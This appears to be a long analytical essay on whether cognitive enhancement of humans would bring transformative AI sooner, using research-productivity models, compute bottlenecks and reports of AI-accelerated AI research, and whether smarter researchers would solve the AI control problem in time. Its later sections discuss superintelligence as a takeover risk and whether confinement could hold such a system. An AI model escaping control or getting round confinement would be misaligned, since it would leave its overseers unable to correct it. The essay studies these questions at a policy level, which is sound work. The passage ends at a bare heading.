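Success in science requires much more than a high IQ. Lubinski and Benbow (2006), in *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years*, found that mathematical talent is most promising when it comes with strong spatial ability, an interest in investigating things and a liking for theory. McCabe and colleagues' results on working hours also suggest that a high IQ is not enough.

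Scientific output is also far more unequal than IQ. Of the 714 elite graduate students, only 62, or 9%, later published at least 75 papers, and only 18 earned 20 patents. *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* cites a tally of more than 5.5 billion lives saved by about 100 scientists. That tally exaggerates the inequality, because other people would probably have made many of the same discoveries a few years later.

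A participant in the LessWrong exchange suggested that the inequality might arise because output depends on several factors multiplied together. Someone who is 50% better than a colleague in ability and four other factors, such as persistence and choice of problem, would produce 7.6 times as much (1.5⁵).

Great scientists need other traits besides a high IQ, but raising IQ could still increase their number. Suppose that only one person in a hundred with an IQ above 145 has those other traits. If enhancement doubles the number of people above 145 without changing how common the other traits are among them, it also doubles the number who have both. Most of the additional people above 145 would still not be great scientists. Enhancement would also do less if it weakened the other traits, for example if a drug improved people's memory but worsened their sleep.

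### A guess of 20%

One LessWrong user tried to estimate the benefit of a hypothetical pill that raised performance on IQ tests by one SD without side effects. If every current scientist took it and funding stayed the same, the user's best guess was that the journals *Science* and *Nature* would have to expand by 20% to keep their standards unchanged, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 100%.

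Spread evenly over 15 points, a 20% increase is about 1.2% more top work per point. Raising every scientist by 6 points would then add about 8%, with a range of 1% to 32%. The SMPY figures suggest a much steeper slope. If output doubled every 10 points, a 15-point gain would nearly triple it. But the SMPY comparison includes the effect of ability on whether people go into science at all, while the pill is only for people who are already scientists and have no extra money to spend. For them, 20% seems a reasonable guess, and the wide interval is appropriate.

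Other users disagreed in both directions. One expected the benefit to grow with IQ, because a cleverer researcher wastes less time on approaches that fail. Another, more sceptical, thought the pill might do harm, because many people who call themselves scientists do not really follow the scientific method and would become better at fooling themselves. The user who made the guess asked whether a pill that lowered IQ would then improve science, and the sceptic said no. But if neither a rise nor a fall would help, scientists' IQs must already happen to be almost exactly the best for science, which is hard to believe. The sceptic later suggested that lower IQs might help after all, which would avoid this coincidence.

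### Jobs, money and missing Newtons

The guess of 20% is much smaller than the multipliers in the table, mainly because it holds the number of scientists fixed. Suppose there are only enough research jobs for the 0.135% of people with the highest IQs, those above 145. If everyone gains 3 points, the same people get the jobs, and on the LessWrong guess they do about 4% more top work. If there were instead a job for everyone above 145, the same gain would increase the number of researchers by about 90%.

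The result is similar if a tenth of people gain 12 points. They would take more than half of the jobs, and the average IQ of the people in those jobs would rise by 3 to 4 points, but research would again speed up by only about 4%. An observer could easily overestimate the effect of enhancement, because many of the enhanced people would be replacing others who were nearly as good.

Real hiring is less strict than this, because a field can create jobs when good people are available. A fast-growing industry with money to spend could hire many more researchers than a university system with a fixed budget. The tail multipliers therefore apply best to fields that are short of talent.

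A commenter in another online discussion argued that if more people do not produce more geniuses, more clever people may not either. Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700, and very few of them were intellectuals, yet it had Newton. There are now perhaps a thousand times as many trained composers as in the Vienna of Mozart and Beethoven, but not a thousand Mozarts. The commenter blamed a shortage of attention. Researchers can read only so many papers, so the number of researchers whose work gets noticed grows much more slowly than the total number.

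Others replied that people remember those times and places because they had a Newton or a Mozart, and that early scientists had easier discoveries left to make. One asked whether anyone seriously thought that science could shrink to its size in 1700 and progress just as fast. This is a good answer to the claim that the number of scientists makes no difference, but the original commenter only needs the weaker claim that progress increases far less than proportionally with that number, which is quite plausible.

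Population growth is also an imperfect comparison for enhancement. Doubling the population doubles the number of taxpayers who can fund research, whereas enhancement would add talent without adding taxpayers, so it is more likely to run into a shortage of research jobs. But raising average ability increases the share of people at the highest levels, which population growth does not.

Much talent already goes to waste. Agarwal and Gaule found that Olympiad participants from low-income countries published 34% fewer mathematics papers and received 56% fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score. They roughly estimate that removing the disadvantage of coming from a poorer country would raise the whole group's output by 10% in papers and 17% in citations. That is at least as much as the LessWrong guess implies for a 6-point gain, and it requires no new biology. The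 gap also suggests that enhanced children in poor countries would contribute less than equally able children in rich ones.

### How many would choose AI

Very able people go into many fields. In the two SMPY groups that Lubinski, Benbow and Kell followed, 2.3% became top executives at large or well-known companies and 2.4% became lawyers at major firms or organizations. Together, these executives and lawyers slightly outnumber the 4.1% who had tenure at major research universities. Even among the Olympiad participants, only about 22% earned a doctorate in mathematics. Lubinski and Benbow did not see such choices as a loss. In a passage quoted by Medical Xpress (2007), they describe mathematically gifted people who work outside engineering and the physical sciences as contributing to society.

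People's choice of field is partly predictable from their abilities. *Contrasting intellectual patterns predict creativity in the arts and sciences* (Park, 2007) followed 2,409 people from the top 1% of ability for more than 25 years. Their total test scores at 13 helped predict how much they achieved, and the difference between their maths and verbal scores helped predict whether they achieved it in the arts or the sciences. Enhancement that raised both kinds of ability equally would therefore produce more novelists as well as more programmers.

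None of these studies counts people who chose AI. Only two of McCabe and colleagues' 152 leaders had graduate degrees in computer science, but the researchers had recruited the students by discipline in 1992, so the figure is weak evidence of what such people would choose now. Two more recent sources describe people who are already in AI, so they cannot show what share of the most able people go into it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) updated a data set on 675 researchers whose papers had been accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019, and traced where they had studied and worked. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the United States still has more AI talent than any other country but is attracting newcomers at the lowest rate in over a decade.

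The best arguments for expecting a large share are in tsvibt's *HIA and X-risk part 2*, which collects reasons to think enhancement might be dangerous, including some tsvibt does not believe. Very clever people may tend to like technical, ambitious work that is full of puzzles and can be done alone at a computer. AI companies also offer money and status, and could deliberately recruit enhanced people. Many people already join these companies despite prominent warnings about the dangers, so children who grow up with the same warnings may too.

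tsvibt expects the larger direct effect to be on a different kind of AI research. Scaling up methods that already work depends heavily on money and computers, while the search for fundamentally new methods depends more on difficult ideas, which is where extra intelligence should help most. This second kind is also cheaper and harder to regulate.

In the first part of the series, tsvibt speculated that some clever children end up in AI because school stifles them, other children bully them and they have few equals to talk to. Such people might be drawn to powerful projects they can pursue without anyone's permission. With many more clever children around, fewer would be isolated, and more might prefer doing science together to building a machine to do it. tsvibt has no idea how common this path into AI is, and says it could account for 4% of cases or 40%.

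The accelerator claim can hold even if only a small share of the extra people go into AI. Suppose 1% of people with IQs above 145 do so. If enhancement doubles the number of people above 145 without changing their preferences, the number who go into AI also doubles. To cancel that increase, enhanced people would have to be only half as likely to choose AI as equally clever people are today. A difference that large seems unlikely on present evidence, but children from embryos selected in 2026 will not choose their careers until the 2040s, and by then the jobs for human researchers in AI may be very different, or very few.

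## How much sooner AI would arrive

Faster research can save only part of the time that the research would otherwise have taken. If AI is R years away at the current pace and enhancement multiplies the pace by s, the remaining work takes R/s years. The time saved is therefore

R − R/s

Let R be the number of years AI would still take to arrive at the ordinary pace of research, counted from the day enhanced researchers start work. Doubling the pace saves half of R, and no amount of enhancement can save more than R. If producing enhanced researchers takes decades, R may be small by the time they start.

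### The forecast of 2050

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which four groups were asked by what year they thought there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that machines could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Of the 100 most-cited AI authors, 29 replied, and their median year for a 50% chance was 2050, the date Bostrom used when he wrote about enhancement in The Conversation. The median for all 170 respondents was 2040, largely because 72 of them had attended conferences on AGI and expected it sooner.

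The top authors disagreed widely about the date. Their average answer was 2072, raised by a few very late answers, and the standard deviation was 110 years.

Suppose that AI is due in 2050 and that a drug reaches every AI researcher in 2020, so R is 30. If the drug makes research 1% faster, it saves about 3.6 months. If it makes research 10% faster, it saves about 2.7 years. Both values of s are illustrative. The 1% figure comes from Bostrom's thought experiment, and no drug trial gives much reason to believe the 10% figure. If AI is due in 2040 instead, the savings fall to 2.4 months and 1.8 years.

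Genetic selection saves less time on this baseline. If the first large enhanced generation starts work in 2050, roughly the early end of Bostrom's estimate, R is zero and selection saves no time. If AI would otherwise arrive in 2100, R would be 50, and progress at 1.5 times the original pace would save about 17 years.

That is a large saving, but it requires AI to arrive later than the experts thought likely. The top authors' median estimate of the year by which AI had a 90% chance of arriving was 2070. If AI were due in 2070, the same increase in pace would save 6.7 years. So even in 2014, the typical expert gave less than a 10% chance to the scenarios in which genetic selection could bring AI forward by more than a decade.

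### Duplicated effort

The simple model assumes that a 10% gain in what researchers can do makes progress 10% faster. Economists replace this assumption with a research production function, an equation that relates progress to the inputs of research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use this one for AI:

rate of improvement in algorithms = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

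A is the quality of existing algorithms, L is researchers' labour and K is the computing power they use for experiments. F combines L and K into a single quantity of research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for duplicated effort. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. If φ is below 1, each additional percentage improvement takes more effort than the last.

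Researchers who work in parallel sometimes have the same idea or wait for each other's results, so research speed grows more slowly than the number of researchers. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) assume that speed is proportional to the number of researchers raised to a power, which is 0.7 for an AI company that grows from 800 employees to 4,000 and 0.3 for one that grows from 4,000 to 200,000. Adding 10% more researchers speeds up research by 6.9% with an exponent of 0.7, and by 2.9% with an exponent of 0.3.

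This penalty applies more to adding researchers than to making existing ones more productive. A researcher who gets 10% more done in a day doesn't duplicate anyone's work by doing so. Bostrom compared his 1% drug to adding 100,000 scientists to the world's 10 million, but with an exponent of 0.7 it would take about 143,000 extra scientists to speed up research by 1%. This may be why 80,000 Hours described the drug as worth "at least" 100,000. The exponent matters more for enhancement that increases the number of people able to do research, since those people would duplicate work like any other extra researchers.

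### Harder ideas

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that maintaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. It also found rising research effort and falling research productivity across many industries. According to Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, crop research grew by a factor of 6 to 24 while soybean yields kept rising by about 1% a year.

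Enhancement saves less time when fields respond to harder ideas by hiring more people. If research effort grows every year, a large workforce does most of the research near the end, and a fixed percentage gain adds only as much as a short period of growth would have added anyway. Harder ideas alone do not reduce the saving. If research effort stayed constant, R would already include the slowdown, and enhancement would still save R − R/s.

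An 18-fold increase over about 45 years is growth of roughly 6.5% a year. If AI research effort grows at a rate g, and enhancement multiplies it by s from now on, the remaining work takes

(1/g) × ln(1 + (e^(gR) − 1)/s)

years instead of R. However far away AI is, the saving can never exceed ln(s)/g, which is the time in which effort would have grown by the same factor without enhancement. At 6.5% a year, a 10% gain is worth at most about a year and a half. In a field that grows faster than the chip industry did, it is worth less.

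Alexander considers an explanation of Bloom and colleagues' results that would make enhancement more promising, but he doubts that it is the main one. Perhaps only the best researchers make real progress, and since they were already in the field, the people who joined later added little. In that case, head counts exaggerate the growth of useful effort, and raising ability would help far more than hiring. Alexander objects that a larger population should also contain more geniuses, and progress has not grown to match. He thinks the easy discoveries have already been made. A seventeenth-century experimenter found phosphorus in his urine, while discovering element 117 took an international collaboration with facilities in Tennessee and Russia.

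In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes the most extreme version of this view, though he does not hold it. In what he calls an "intelligence fizzle", millions of von Neumanns would accomplish only logarithmically more than one. A million would then accomplish just twice as much as a thousand, and even Bostrom's planet of geniuses would hardly make AI arrive sooner.

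Against this, Yudkowsky points out that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. This suggests that better brains did not become exponentially harder to make. It is weaker evidence about how much better brains can discover in a mature field, which the accelerator claim depends on.

### Computing power as a second input

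AI researchers need computers to test their ideas. In the simplest version of F, labour and computing power are equally important, and research effort is proportional to the square root of each. Researchers who become 10% more productive then increase research effort by only 4.9%. The table applies this, and the growth of research effort, to the three cases above:

| Gain in researchers' productivity | Simple model | Effort grows 6.5% a year | Effort grows, and computing power is an equal input |
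|---|---|---|---|
| 1% from 2020, AI due in 2050 | 3.6 months | 1.6 months | 0.8 months |
| 10% from 2020, AI due in 2050 | 2.7 years | 1.2 years | 0.6 years |
| 50% from 2050, AI due in 2100 | 16.7 years | 5.9 years | 3.0 years |

The square root is a compromise between two views of how AI research works. On one view, clever researchers can make up for a shortage of computers by choosing their experiments better or running smaller ones. On the other, they must eventually test each idea on a large scale, and cleverness can't reduce the computing power that test needs. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, labour and computing power can largely replace each other, and when it is 0, extra labour is useless without extra computing power.

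Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four AI developers, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Comparing these changes directly gives σ = 2.58, which makes computing power and researchers look like good substitutes. But the largest models also grew, which made near-full-scale experiments more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted such experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

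Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Both come from 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That ratio came from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Keeping the ratio fixed is a particular problem for the second estimate, because it implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed.

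The disagreement over σ matters less for modest enhancement than for large gains. Suppose labour and computing power each account for half of a company's research costs. If researchers become 10% more productive, research speeds up by 5.0% with a σ of 2.58 and by 3.8% with a σ of 0.1. If they become 50% more productive, it speeds up by 24% with the higher σ and by less than 8% with the lower one. With the lower σ, even infinitely productive researchers could not speed up research by more than about 8%. The need for computing power is therefore a much stronger objection to the planet of von Neumanns than to the 1% drug, unless σ is exactly 0.

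Developers also need computing power to train the finished model. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing power behind the largest training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year, while better algorithms have made training about 3 times as efficient each year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about 42% of the combined growth. If algorithms improved 10% faster and chip purchases did not change, overall progress would be only about 4% faster.

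A drug that only AI researchers took would run into this limit. Enhancing the whole population might not, since it would also reach the people who design chips and build power stations. But those people have harder ideas to deal with too, and a new chip factory takes time to build however capable its designer is.

### SlowCorp

In a thought experiment, Greenblatt and Lifland compare three AI companies with the same total computing power but very different researchers. NormalCorp resembles a future leading developer, with 4,000 employees and a year to work. SlowCorp has only a week and 800 employees, none of them better than NormalCorp's median researcher. AutomatedCorp has the equivalent of 50 years and 200,000 employees, all of them world-class.

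Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved in its week. The argument is that anyone who agrees should also expect AutomatedCorp to be at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times. Someone who thinks better labour would make little difference, because computing power is the bottleneck, has to explain why much worse labour would slow progress so much.

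The guesses are fairly close to the square-root model. With Greenblatt and Lifland's exponent for duplicated effort, NormalCorp has about 150 times as much effective labour as SlowCorp, before counting its better researchers. If that makes it 10 times as fast, progress is proportional to labour raised to the power of 0.46. The same calculation for AutomatedCorp gives 0.59. This only checks whether the guesses are consistent, and they could still be wrong.

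One possible reply is that companies already balance their spending, so more of any one input would add little. Similarly, a farmer with the right amount of water for a field would lose most of the crop without it but gain little from a hundred times as much. Greenblatt is sceptical, partly because the computing power that AI researchers use has grown more than ten-million-fold in about 12 years without an obvious point at which one input stopped mattering. AI companies also can't pay for much faster or better employees, because such people don't exist. If so, biological enhancement would provide something that money currently can't buy, and the share of a company's budget spent on salaries could understate its value.

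The thought experiment applies less to enhancement than to automation, because most of AutomatedCorp's advantage comes from speed and numbers, and enhanced people would think at roughly the same speed as everyone else. Enhancement would mainly produce better researchers. Greenblatt and Lifland expect the quality of the best researchers to matter more than the quality of the median researcher, so a method that improved only average researchers might do little. Embryo selection would raise both, but it would add proportionally more people at the top.

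### AI as the accelerator

Biological enhancement has not yet noticeably sped up AI research, but AI has. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the AI evaluation group METR, examines how much Anthropic's own models were speeding up its work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

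The estimate is uncertain. On Anthropic's version of a standard index of AI capabilities, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8). Including models from all developers reduced the ratio to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check this guess.

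Other estimates from 2026 were lower. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and that Anthropic had put it at 1.5 or more about six weeks before METR's assessment. Mowshowitz also concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but the unreleased models make a lasting acceleration hard to deny.

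Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much extra labour a doubling requires. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Progress in AI comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If only algorithms speed up, they have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
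2. If labour and computing power are equally important for finding better algorithms, labour has to increase by the square of that speed-up. Allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, which gives 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the multiplier has to keep rising to sustain the new pace. After several months, it may have to be about 10.

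Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, close to the tenfold speed-up Cotra describes. She stresses that this is more like letting each researcher live through ten days while one passes for everyone else than like giving each of them nine colleagues. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same by hiring any number of people.

In the same model, if human researchers became 10% more productive, algorithms would improve 4.9% faster and AI as a whole would progress 2.4% to 3.3% faster. If AI were otherwise ten years away, it would arrive three or four months sooner, compared with almost eleven months sooner in the simple model.

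Enhancement would have to be very large to match what AI has done. The LessWrong guess was that 15 IQ points would produce 20% more top research. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take about 190 points. If output instead doubled every 10 points, as patents seemed to among mathematically gifted children, the same gain would take 33 points. These estimates differ widely, but even the lower one is several times what parents can get from embryo selection.

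METR's finding still supports the accelerator claim in one way. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that it counts against strong versions of the computing bottleneck. Growth in computing power had not accelerated, so if experiments strictly limited progress, a sudden increase in labour should have made little difference. Davidson still thinks computing power could become a bottleneck later. But if METR is right about the cause, more cognitive labour does bring better AI sooner, as Bostrom assumed when he wrote about smarter humans.

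### A one-off gain and a feedback loop

AI can also contribute to its own improvement faster than biological enhancement can, because a better model can help build the next one within months.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong this loop has to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They estimate that each additional point on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Using engineers' reports of how much AI helped them, they put the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of coding agents, and rising. On those numbers, AI speeds up research, but the acceleration would fade if the other inputs stopped growing. They published this in September 2026, before METR's assessment, which led Davidson to raise his estimate of the loop's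 strength. He is still unsure whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself, but even if it isn't, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

Such a loop would not lengthen a head start already gained from human enhancement. If smarter researchers had built the first useful coding agents six months sooner, everything that followed from those agents would also have arrived about six months sooner, or slightly less if the necessary chips were not ready.

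This allows a rough estimate of the effect of lower lead exposure, the one form of enhancement that may already have affected AI. Suppose it added 5 IQ points to all the researchers who built today's systems, and that the LessWrong guess is right. They would have done about 6% more top work. If computing power counts equally with research effort, and effort grows by 6.5% a year, AI would now be less than six months further ahead than it would otherwise have been. The true figure is probably smaller, because many of those researchers did not grow up in America and AI research has grown faster than chip research did.

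### What smarter people could still speed up

Automation could make human ability more valuable for a while. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research as a set of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, some of which only humans can do. If AI does nine tenths of the work almost instantly and computing power is plentiful, the tenth left to humans takes up nearly all of the project's time. If people do that tenth 10% faster, the whole project speeds up by almost 10%.

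Some evidence suggests that such tasks remain. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are rapidly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. Models do less well where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and judged none of the results useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than humans did. If research judgement stays difficult for machines, a drug that improved it in humans would be worth much more than the square-root model implies.

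No known drug does that, and the period in which it would help may be short. Mowshowitz relays an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic's models lead its research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation uses one company's data, and the last human tasks could take much longer to automate than the trend suggests. But enhancement would still have to arrive before those tasks were automated.

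Enhancement would also save less time if AI were already speeding up research. If ten years of work remain at the old pace and AI doubles the pace, five years are left. Even on the simple model, a drug that made research 1% faster would then save 18 days instead of 36. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, so a 10% gain in human ability is worth about two years of ordinary growth. The same paper projects that once AI research effort is comparable to human effort, it will grow about 25-fold a year, or 10% every eleven days.

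Genetic selection would bring AI 17 years sooner in the simple model, or three years sooner in the fuller one, but both estimates now depend on AI research stalling for decades. If governments caused the stall by banning further development, smarter researchers would not bring AI any closer until the ban ended.

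## Whether earlier AI built by smarter people would be safer

If smarter researchers bring AI forward by six months, the people working on the control problem have six months less to solve it. But if they are smarter too, they may get more done in the time that remains. In chapter 14 of his 2014 book, Bostrom argued that enhancement would on balance help with the control problem. His argument runs roughly as follows:

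1. Smarter people would speed up many kinds of work at once, including AI, the control problem and the rest of technology.
2. Speeding up everything equally reduces the dangers that build up over time, but does little about the danger of a single dangerous change.
3. The arrival of superintelligence is a single dangerous change, and a worse danger than the others.
4. The speed-up would not be equal. The control problem needs foresight, because its solvers may get only one attempt, whereas AI can also advance through trial and error and better hardware. Extra ability should therefore help more with control.

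The first three premises leave the largest danger about where it was, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on the fourth.

### State risks and step risks

A state risk comes from being in a particular situation, and it grows with the time spent there. *State vs. step risk*, an EA Forum topic page that credits the distinction to Bostrom, gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, and it does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The page suggests that AI is perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

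Reaching superintelligence sooner reduces state risks only if superintelligence then removes them. Bostrom expected it to, because it could protect people from asteroids and pandemics and would make fewer mistakes with dangerous new technologies than humans do.

The speed-ups that biological enhancement could plausibly produce would only slightly reduce the time civilization is exposed to dangers other than AI. Suppose that those dangers together have a 0.1% chance of destroying civilization each year, and that the transition to superintelligence has a 10% chance of doing so. If genetic selection brought AI forward by three years, it would remove 0.3 percentage points of risk from the other dangers. Raising the risk of the transition from 10% to 10.3% would cancel that benefit. These percentages are only illustrative, but anyone who thinks AI is far more dangerous than everything else should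 reach a similar result.

The benefit is larger for someone who cares only about people who are already alive. Bostrom calls this the person-affecting perspective. The impersonal perspective also values the lives of people who might exist later. Roughly 0.7% of the world's population dies each year. If a superintelligence could prevent those deaths, getting it three years earlier would save about 2% of the people now alive, which would justify a noticeably higher step risk. Katja Grace adds in *Superintelligence 27*, a later instalment of her reading group, that once other technologies offered a modest chance of greatly extending life, people who took the person-affecting view would have much more to lose from a catastrophe and should become cautious again.

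State risks may also be higher than they look. Grace summarizes Kenzi Amodei's argument for this. Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars, but nobody has seen signs of a civilization that has spread through space. At least one step between a star and such a civilization must therefore be extremely unlikely. If that step is still ahead of humanity, something usually stops civilizations at about this stage or later. The cause is probably not the kind of superintelligence Bostrom feared, because a machine that took over the universe would be visible too. The years before AI would then be more dangerous than Bostrom assumed, and there would be more reason to hurry.

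Commenters on the instalment replied that an AI could destroy its makers without colonizing space. One also thought the known dangers combined were not nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilization, which suggests that the unlikely step is in the past. The second reply seems stronger, though it doesn't rule out dangers nobody has thought of.

### Speeding up everything at once

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, turn the point about state risks into an economic model. They assume that each level of technology, A, has its own yearly risk of catastrophe, δ(A). The total risk over all future levels is

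cumulative risk = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

Ȧ is the speed at which technology advances, so 1/Ȧ is the time the world spends at each level. If technology advances twice as fast, the world spends half as long at each level and the cumulative risk halves. The chance of survival is e^(−cumulative risk), so if cumulative risk falls from 0.2 to 0.1, for example, the chance of survival rises from 82% to 90%.

This holds even if the next technologies are more dangerous than the present ones. The yearly risk would then rise sooner, which would look alarming, but it would also fall sooner. If it never falls far enough, the cumulative risk is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. Halting technological progress does not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that returning the world to 1924 would largely mean going through the nuclear standoffs again.

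However, the result applies only if everything that affects the risk speeds up equally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which the yearly risk is the level of dangerous technology, which grows as (1 + t)^0.5, multiplied by a factor that falls as (1 + t)^−2 as safety measures improve. The cumulative risk is then 2, and the chance of long-run survival is about 14%. If dangerous technology instead grows as (1 + t)^1.5 and safety measures improve no faster than before, the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of long-run survival is zero.

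Acceleration has an ambiguous effect on step risks, even in theory. If the odds of disaster in a dangerous experiment are fixed, as in a round of Russian roulette, running it earlier doesn't change them. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that sensible policy makes acceleration safer under a wider range of conditions, because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Enhancement that sped up AI more than the rest of the economy would lose part of this advantage, since society would be poorer when AI arrived than if AI had come later.

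### Why the control problem might gain more

It helps to treat AI and the control problem as a race. Suppose that, at the ordinary pace, AI will arrive in 30 years and researchers will solve the control problem in 33. Enhancement could change this in several ways:

| Speed-up of AI | Speed-up of control | AI arrives after | Solution arrives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30 years | 33 years |
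| 20% | 20% | 25.0 | 27.5 |
| 5% | 20% | 28.6 | 27.5 |
| 20% | 5% | 25.0 | 31.4 |

If cognitive enhancement speeds up AI development and work on controlling AI equally, AI still arrives before the solution to controlling it. The solution comes first only if enhancement speeds up work on control at least 10% more than it speeds up AI development.

tsvibt explains why control might gain more in much the same way as Bostrom. Someone trying to build a powerful AI can fail many times, because an AI that is too weak kills nobody, and each failure provides information for the next attempt. Someone trying to make a powerful AI safe may get no second attempt. They have to work out in advance what would go wrong, which should depend more on intelligence than learning from failures does.

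A second reason is that AI progress depends heavily on computing power, so in Ajeya Cotra's model of AI research, making human researchers 10% more productive speeds it up by only about 3%. Work on control that required only thought would speed up by the full 10%. In the 30-year race, a solution that would otherwise have been up to about two years late would then arrive in time. If work on control depended on computers as much as the search for better algorithms does, it would speed up by about 5%, enough to make up roughly six months.

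This puts the safety argument in some tension with the accelerator claim. The more AI depends on hardware, the less enhancement would accelerate it, and the more enhancement would help with control by comparison. If AI depended only on good ideas, enhancement would accelerate it a great deal and would not favor control in this way.

Smarter people might also make AI safer by building it sooner, when less computing power is available. *Superintelligence 27* summarizes Bostrom's view that builders with more computing power need less understanding and are more likely to rely on brute force. A large stock of spare computers could also make an intelligence explosion faster and let small, careless projects compete. If better ideas brought AI forward by three years, hardware would have three fewer years to grow. Enhanced chip designers would offset part of this benefit by speeding up hardware progress.

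The premise that control allows only one attempt is less secure, because it depends on how quickly AI goes from human level to far beyond it. If that takes decades, developers can watch weaker systems misbehave and correct their methods, so trial and error will help with control too. tsvibt doubts that this would be enough, because he thinks most of the important problems appear only in actual AGI. If so, experiments on earlier systems would reveal little about those problems, and foresight would matter as much as Bostrom thought, but researchers would also find it hard to tell whether their foresight was any good.

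Automation might make cognitive enhancement more helpful to control relative to AI development, because AI models still do less well at work that is hard to check. If machines take over the easily checked parts of research and people keep the conceptual part of the control problem, improving human ability will mostly help control. Enhancement would then be a better way to improve safety than it was in 2014, though the race would still not be safe, because the same machines would be accelerating AI.

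Enhanced people might also be better at supervising AI. *Superintelligence 27* makes a similar point about emulations, that control is probably easier when the controllers are closer in ability to the AI. A few extra IQ points would hardly narrow the gap to a superintelligence, but they could help people supervise the first systems that slightly exceed human ability.

### Whether enhancement counts as a protective technology

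Bostrom's general rule for such cases is differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangers of other technologies. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the term to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. There, Bostrom listed intelligence augmentation, information technology and surveillance among the technologies that could reduce a wide range of risks, and saw a strong initial case for pursuing them vigorously.

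The same paper also described superintelligence as especially worth promoting, because it would reduce the danger from nanotechnology. On that view, if enhancement accelerates AI, that is another argument for enhancement, because it would bring a protective technology sooner. In 2014, Bostrom still wanted superintelligence to come before advanced nanotechnology, for the same reason. But if AI is the main danger, bringing it forward is a drawback that the other benefits of enhancement have to outweigh. Nielsen suspects that few people today would call work on superintelligence protective.

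Nielsen also doubts the category is clear enough to be useful. Some people tell him brain-computer interfaces are obviously protective, since they might put humans on a more equal footing with AI. Others find them obviously dangerous, since a company or government could use them to influence or dominate individuals. Biological enhancement is just as hard to classify, because it would help with whatever work the enhanced people chose to do. Nielsen recommends re-evaluating such technologies regularly and getting independent opinions from different sources.

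Gregor Betz's argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* uses differential technological development to argue both for and against slowing enhancement. Both arguments also assume that superintelligence is dangerous. The argument in favor of enhancement further assumes that people can control a superintelligence only by designing its values, because it would find ways around any attempt to confine it. If strong enough confinement could work, control would be a more ordinary engineering problem, and there would be less reason to expect very high human intelligence to help.

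Betz also sets out an argument that starting a large AI research effort early would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence. According to this argument, society will prepare seriously only once such an effort is under way, and an early effort would take longer because more basic technology would remain to be developed. Enhancement weakens the argument because enhanced researchers would finish sooner, leaving less time to prepare unless they also persuaded society to start preparing earlier.

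### Yudkowsky's argument for slower growth

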